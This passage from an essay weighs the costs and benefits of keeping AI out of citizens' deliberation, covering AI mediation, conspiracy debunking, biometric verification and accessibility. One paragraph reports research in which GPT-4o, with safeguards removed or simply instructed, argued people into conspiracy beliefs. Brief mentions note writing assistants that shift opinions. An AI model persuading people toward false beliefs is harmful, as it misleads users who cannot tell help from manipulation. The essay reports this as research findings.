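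AI was involved in almost every stage. Models wrote the answers that people ranked, and in one version of the process a model also proposed the changes to the Spec. In another version, a researcher read people's responses and noticed that they would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model applying the Spec had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may have influenced its rankings. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec.

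Deliberative polls give people more time to think, but the recent ones on AI haven't excluded AI from the process. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum backed by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the online platform they used "AI-assisted". Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks, but became more open to those uses if a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports the same findings but doesn't commit the company to any particular change.

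Similar exercises have addressed public policy. A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. That poll concerned rules for decision-making algorithms, not the behaviour of one model. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens help draft, test and revise the constitution of a publicly developed model. This would give a government an obvious place to try an AI-free panel.

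Landemore suggests starting with AI because it is faster. Chatbots would first consult people around the world and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. Online groups with AI facilitators would then revise it, and citizens' assemblies would follow if time allowed. Landemore recognises that the models aren't neutral and may flatten moral differences between societies, and relies on the later stages to correct this. But people who begin with an AI-written draft may spend their time improving it and never think of what it left out. To help find such omissions, at least one assembly could write its own principles before seeing the draft.

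A company could try something much smaller first. The next time OpenAI asks 1,000 people to rank answers, it could have a random half work without AI and let the others use a chatbot, all in the same supervised room. With 500 people in each half judging independently, it could reliably detect a gap of about nine percentage points between the halves on any answer that everyone had ranked.

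## What does excluding AI cost, and who pays?

If participants were split to compare deliberation with and without AI, the half without it would miss whatever a good chatbot could have told them. Excluding AI would also keep some people from taking part at all, such as those who need it to write in English, and moderators could wrongly accuse people of using it.

### Help with reaching agreement

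The best-known evidence that AI can help people deliberate comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions as votes to choose which drafts to show. Members ranked these drafts, wrote private criticisms of the winner, and then ranked a revised set.

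To compare the machine with people, the researchers chose one member of each of 75 other groups to act as mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional.

The machine also left groups less divided. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was roughly one extra person changing sides for every five groups. The gap didn't grow among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It did grow in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that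 much of the benefit came from having a mediator at all.

An enclave could therefore keep part of this benefit by training human mediators. They would be slower, since the machine wrote its statements in seconds and people needed several minutes. A patients' group of 30 could easily wait that long, but a consultation with 100,000 participants could not rely on human mediators in the same way.

Some critics doubt that the machine produces deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design overvalues agreement and confines each person to writing and rating opinions in private. In the hospital case, the retired nurse would never hear Ana answer her. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, adds that the study didn't measure what participants thought of one another, so the consensus may be partly an illusion.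 Tessler and colleagues themselves accept that private mediation may miss the relationships people build in person.

The machine can't check facts either. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but the assembly heard no expert witnesses. If the participants shared a mistaken belief about prisons, nothing in the procedure would have corrected it.

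*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a compromise in which AI would sort people's contributions and draft a summary that links each phrase to the contributions behind it. Participants could challenge any phrase and would have to approve the final text. This should catch a draft that misrepresents a participant, but it is less likely to catch one that leaves out something nobody had raised.

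### Help with false beliefs

AI can also correct mistaken beliefs that other members of a group don't know how to rebut. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with some of them about that evidence for about eight minutes, and discussed a neutral topic with the rest. The argument reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was just as large two months later in the experiment that followed people up.

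Suppose a member of the patients' group is wrongly convinced that the hospital secretly sells the night-time conversations, and brings a folder of documents to prove it. The other members may not know what the documents are. If they can't consult a chatbot, they may fail to correct the mistake, or come to believe it themselves.

Members of an AI-free enclave might do nearly as well with a human expert who had time to prepare. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied one feature at a time of conversations with an AI model to find out why they changed people's beliefs. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but only by 3.8 points when the model was told to persuade without facts or reasoning. In a second experiment, a single written message tailored to the believer's reasons kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The researchers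 suggest that people could be similarly persuasive if they could supply comparable evidence. An enclave could collect members' factual claims on the first evening and have a specialist answer them in writing by morning. A specialist could manage this for a few claims about one hospital, but not for whatever a thousand people happened to believe.

The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Participants thought the model gave better arguments and more new information when it argued for the theory. The ordinary version of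 GPT-4o had almost the same effect when told to argue for the theory.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, a later correction more than reversed the increase, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. But people could not reliably tell whether the AI was helping or misleading them. Whether an enclave loses more than it gains by excluding AI depends on the model its members would have used. The loss may be small for ordinary political facts, since the British trials described earlier found that chatbots informed people about as well as a web search did.

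### Iris scans and the right to be forgotten

Members must give up personal data to be verified, especially if an enclave is too large or scattered for people to recognise one another. World's dealings with regulators show how hard it is to check that each person enrols only once while respecting their privacy.

In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency, AEPD, ordered World's developer, Tools for Humanity, to stop collecting and processing data in Spain for up to three months. AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024) cites complaints that the company gave people too little information, scanned minors and prevented people from withdrawing consent. When the ban expired, the company made a legally binding commitment not to operate in Spain until Bavaria's data protection authority reached a final decision, according to AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*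 (2024).

The Bavarian authority, BayLDA, issued its decision that December. It announced in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) that the company must give users a proper way to delete their data, obtain explicit consent for some steps, and erase certain records that it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. The company said it would appeal. In the decision, BayLDA (2025) ordered the company to erase iris codes that it had collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024 and still stored for comparison with new users. The company would have a week to erase them once the decision became final.

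Letting people delete their enrolment records conflicts with limiting each person to one credential, because an issuer can recognise a second enrolment only if it keeps some record of the first. If Ana has her iris code erased and returns a month later, the system has nothing to compare her new scan with and may give her another credential.

World argues that its newer system avoids the problem because it anonymises data once it leaves the Orb. The company told AEPD this in January 2026, when it was preparing to reopen in Barcelona and reward users with services and subscriptions instead of tokens. AEPD (2026) replied with a formal warning in February. It considered that an iris code used to establish that someone is unique could still be biometric data, and that the "device" on which users were supposed to control their data seemed in practice to be the company's own app. The company's assessment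 had not settled whether the scans were necessary and proportionate, which includes considering non-biometric alternatives. AEPD was warning of a possible breach and had not found an actual one. The relaunch was postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

Authorities outside Europe have gone further. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning irises and faces there. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for scans, because the money could distort their consent, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. Yoti, another digital identity firm, withdrew its app from Spain in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain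 on September 10*. An appeal could bring the app back.

AEPD notes that a biometric check confined to a person's own device can be less intrusive than one that identifies them among many people. Proving uniqueness by iris scan requires the more intrusive kind. A forum for one hospital's patients could avoid biometric checks by having an independent body post each patient a single-use code in a sealed envelope, after shuffling the envelopes so that nobody knew which patient got which code. Some patients would sell their codes, as they might sell a credential, but none would need an iris scan.

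### People who need AI to take part

A ban on AI is a small inconvenience for a fluent writer, but it could silence a retired nurse who posts through a translation program. Some communities make exceptions for translation, but they didn't design them for people like her. Wikipedia's English and German editions allow AI translations only if the editor checks them, which protects the encyclopedia's accuracy. The nurse couldn't meet that condition because her English is too poor to check the translation. LessWrong's rule, read literally, would put her whole post in a block marked as AI output, which some readers would skip.

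An enclave could ask her to post the original alongside the translation. A bilingual member could then compare disputed passages, and the original would count as her statement if the two differed. At a meeting, a human interpreter could translate for her. This costs more than software, and the organisers should pay for it, since they made the rule.

Disabled people may rely on AI to turn their speech into text or, if they are blind, to describe a chart. A rule against all devices would take away both. A better test is whether a tool conveys what someone means to say or suggests what they might say. Speech recognition mostly conveys what the speaker means. Chart description is less clear-cut because the program chooses what to mention, so a human assistant might describe the chart instead.

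Predictive text is harder still. Someone who types with eye movements may need it to finish a sentence before the discussion moves on, but its suggestions can shift people's opinions as they write. The organisers could switch off suggestions of whole phrases, allow single words, and slow the discussion down. They should agree this privately beforehand, so that members don't have to explain a disability to the whole group. The law in many countries already requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments.

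Online verification excludes others before they have written anything. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) notes that poor people, rural communities and speakers of minority languages have less access to digital technology. Someone without a passport or a smartphone may well depend on the hospital at night, so a forum that requires both would miss some of the patients it most needs to hear from. Accepting paper submissions and a nurse's word that the person is a patient would let some of them take part, but it would also create a few more chances to cheat.

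### People accused of using AI

False accusations harm people who followed the rules, and they can outnumber correct accusations where cheating is rare, as calculated earlier. A member whose posts keep triggering the detector may deliberately add mistakes and remove careful phrasing.

Accusing someone of using AI is also an easy way to avoid their argument. If Ana objects that the night-time model gives wrong doses for children, a manager could reply that her post sounds like ChatGPT. The objection is equally important whoever wrote it, and a pharmacist should check the logs. Authorship matters only when somebody counts her post as evidence of what unaided patients noticed. A moderator who doubts that she wrote it unaided could keep the post in the discussion but leave it out of that count.

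This makes mistakes less damaging, but the organisers would still need a fair procedure. A moderator should ask Ana privately and show her the evidence, and someone other than the accuser should decide. If doubts remain, she could make her next contributions in a supervised session. ICML could justify rejecting reviewers' papers because its hidden phrases were much better evidence than a detector's score. An enclave without such evidence shouldn't impose penalties that harsh.

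### The price of a weekend

Two national assemblies give a rough idea of what a panel costs. Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020 on a budget of about £520,000, or £800 per member per weekend. France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate, which began in 2019, had 150 members, met for seven long weekends and cost about €5.4 million, or €5,100 per member per weekend. The table shows what each panel discussed earlier would cost for one weekend at these rates.

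| Panel | At the British rate | At the French rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' group of 30 | £24,000 | €150,000 |
| 150 people, to find missing objections | £120,000 | €770,000 |
| 4,540 people, to detect a five-point gap | £3.6 million | €23 million |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Prices have risen since 2020, and part of the British assembly moved online because of the pandemic. A single weekend would need almost as much preparation as several, and a very large panel should cost less per person.

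Keeping AI out adds little to the cost. One supervisor for each group of ten, paid £20 an hour for 20 hours, would add £40 per member, or 5% on top of the British rate. Most of the money pays for recruitment, travel, rooms, moderators and experts, which the organisers would need even if members could use AI.

Replacing the panel with an online process run largely by AI would save more. Goldberg and colleagues report that most of the cost of online deliberation tools comes from people's time and expertise rather than the technology, and that analysing one large online discussion in depth typically takes dozens of hours. AI could summarise an enclave's transcript after the final vote without influencing its members. Officials who read only the summary would be relying on a model's choice of what mattered, so somebody should check the summary against the transcript.

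Members also give up their time. A weekend for 4,540 people adds up to 9,080 days, about 40 years of full-time work. People with children, night shifts or insecure jobs are the least able to spare a weekend, and if they drop out, the panel no longer represents them. Paying members and providing childcare would help but would raise the cost further.

Delay can do more harm than any of this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI mediation describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States spent 20 years developing a widely praised formula for allocating donated kidneys. In the meantime, people on the waiting list lived or died under the old one. A panel on the night-time service should therefore have a deadline, and the hospital needs a cautious temporary rule until the panel reports.

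### Who makes the rules

Whoever defines AI influence can decide whose evidence counts. The hospital might reject a patient's analysis of the model's logs because she used a chatbot, but accept its own AI-drafted briefing as background information. To prevent this, the rule should apply equally to organisers, witnesses and members, and somebody with no stake in the outcome should write it before anyone knows which side it favours. It will also need regular revision as AI spreads into ordinary tools. A 2023 ban on chatbots, for example, might not cover the AI summaries that now appear above search results.

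Credential issuers can decide who is allowed to take part. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose models make it harder to tell people from machines online. He also co-founded the company behind World, which sells a way to tell them apart. A public body that relied on World to choose critics of OpenAI's models would have an obvious conflict of interest to explain, even if World treated everyone fairly. Accepting credentials from several issuers would reduce the dependence on any one of them, but would let some people create duplicate accounts.

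A small panel is cheap to bribe. Suppose 82 of 150 members oppose the night-time service and 68 support it. A supplier could reverse the result by paying eight opponents £5,000 each to change sides, a total of £40,000. With the same split among 4,540 members, the supplier would have to bribe 213 people, for about £1.07 million. Organisers can make bribery harder by drawing members in a public lottery, keeping their names secret until they report, and holding secret ballots so that a briber can't check how they voted. None of this prevents a ministry friendly to the supplier from influencing the panel more subtly, by choosing the question and the experts.

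A certificate that a panel worked without AI could also give it more authority than it deserves. With 150 members, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so a vote of 55% to 45% doesn't establish which side most of the public supports. Announcing that "human judgment" had rejected the service would hide this uncertainty. It would also imply that the judgment of people who used AI was less human, which a deaf patient who relied on automatic captions might reasonably resent. The panel can report what it concluded and why, but elected officials or hospital managers are still responsible for the decision.

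### Less strict options

Labelling AI-written text would avoid many of these costs, because nobody would have to leave. But labels don't seem to protect readers from persuasion. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers found that the AI label did not reduce this effect.

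Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but they were persuaded about as much as people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, and the 95% confidence interval makes a reduction of more than two points unlikely. Older participants, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers chose little-discussed policies on which people had weak opinions, and attitudes to AI may have changed since 2024. Still, the result fits the conspiracy experiments, in which telling people that the AI was trying to persuade them made no detectable difference, and the trials of biased writing assistants, in which warnings didn't help.

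Labels are still useful for sorting posts, but disclosure by members can cover AI use that labels miss. Ana can report that she got an objection from a chatbot, which no label on her text could reveal. Disclosure also lets the nurse take part and lets organisers compare the views of people who used AI with those of people who didn't. But it depends on honest answers, and the two groups may have differed before anyone used AI.

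Delaying access to AI preserves more of the group's independence. The patients' group could deliberate without AI until Sunday lunchtime, vote and record its reasons, then spend the afternoon questioning a chatbot and vote again. The member with the folder of documents would get an answer, and the first vote would still be available for checking the model. An extra half-day would add perhaps £200 per member at the British rate. However, members who expect help in the afternoon may try less hard in the morning.

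A temporary enclave excludes AI for a weekend or a month and then dissolves, so its members lose little of AI's help and their standards have no time to drift from everyone else's. A permanent group could protect people for longer, but its members would have to give up far more, and it would probably attract those who already dislike AI.

| Option | What it would preserve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
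| Label AI text | Everyone can take part, and readers can filter | The text still persuades people |
| Disclose AI use | People can use translation and other aids | Dishonest answers and influence people haven't noticed |
| Delay access to AI | A first judgment made without AI, then AI's help | Influence from before the meeting |
| Close the group temporarily | Independent discussion until the group dissolves | Influence from before the meeting, and help during it |
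| Close the group permanently | Some protection from newer AI systems | AI's help, and the views of people who won't give it up |

The options can also be combined. The hospital could run an open forum all year where people disclose their AI use and the nurse posts through her translation program. For one weekend a year, it could also convene 30 patients without AI and have them vote before they consult a chatbot. If the patients raise an objection that the forum has missed, the hospital can investigate it.
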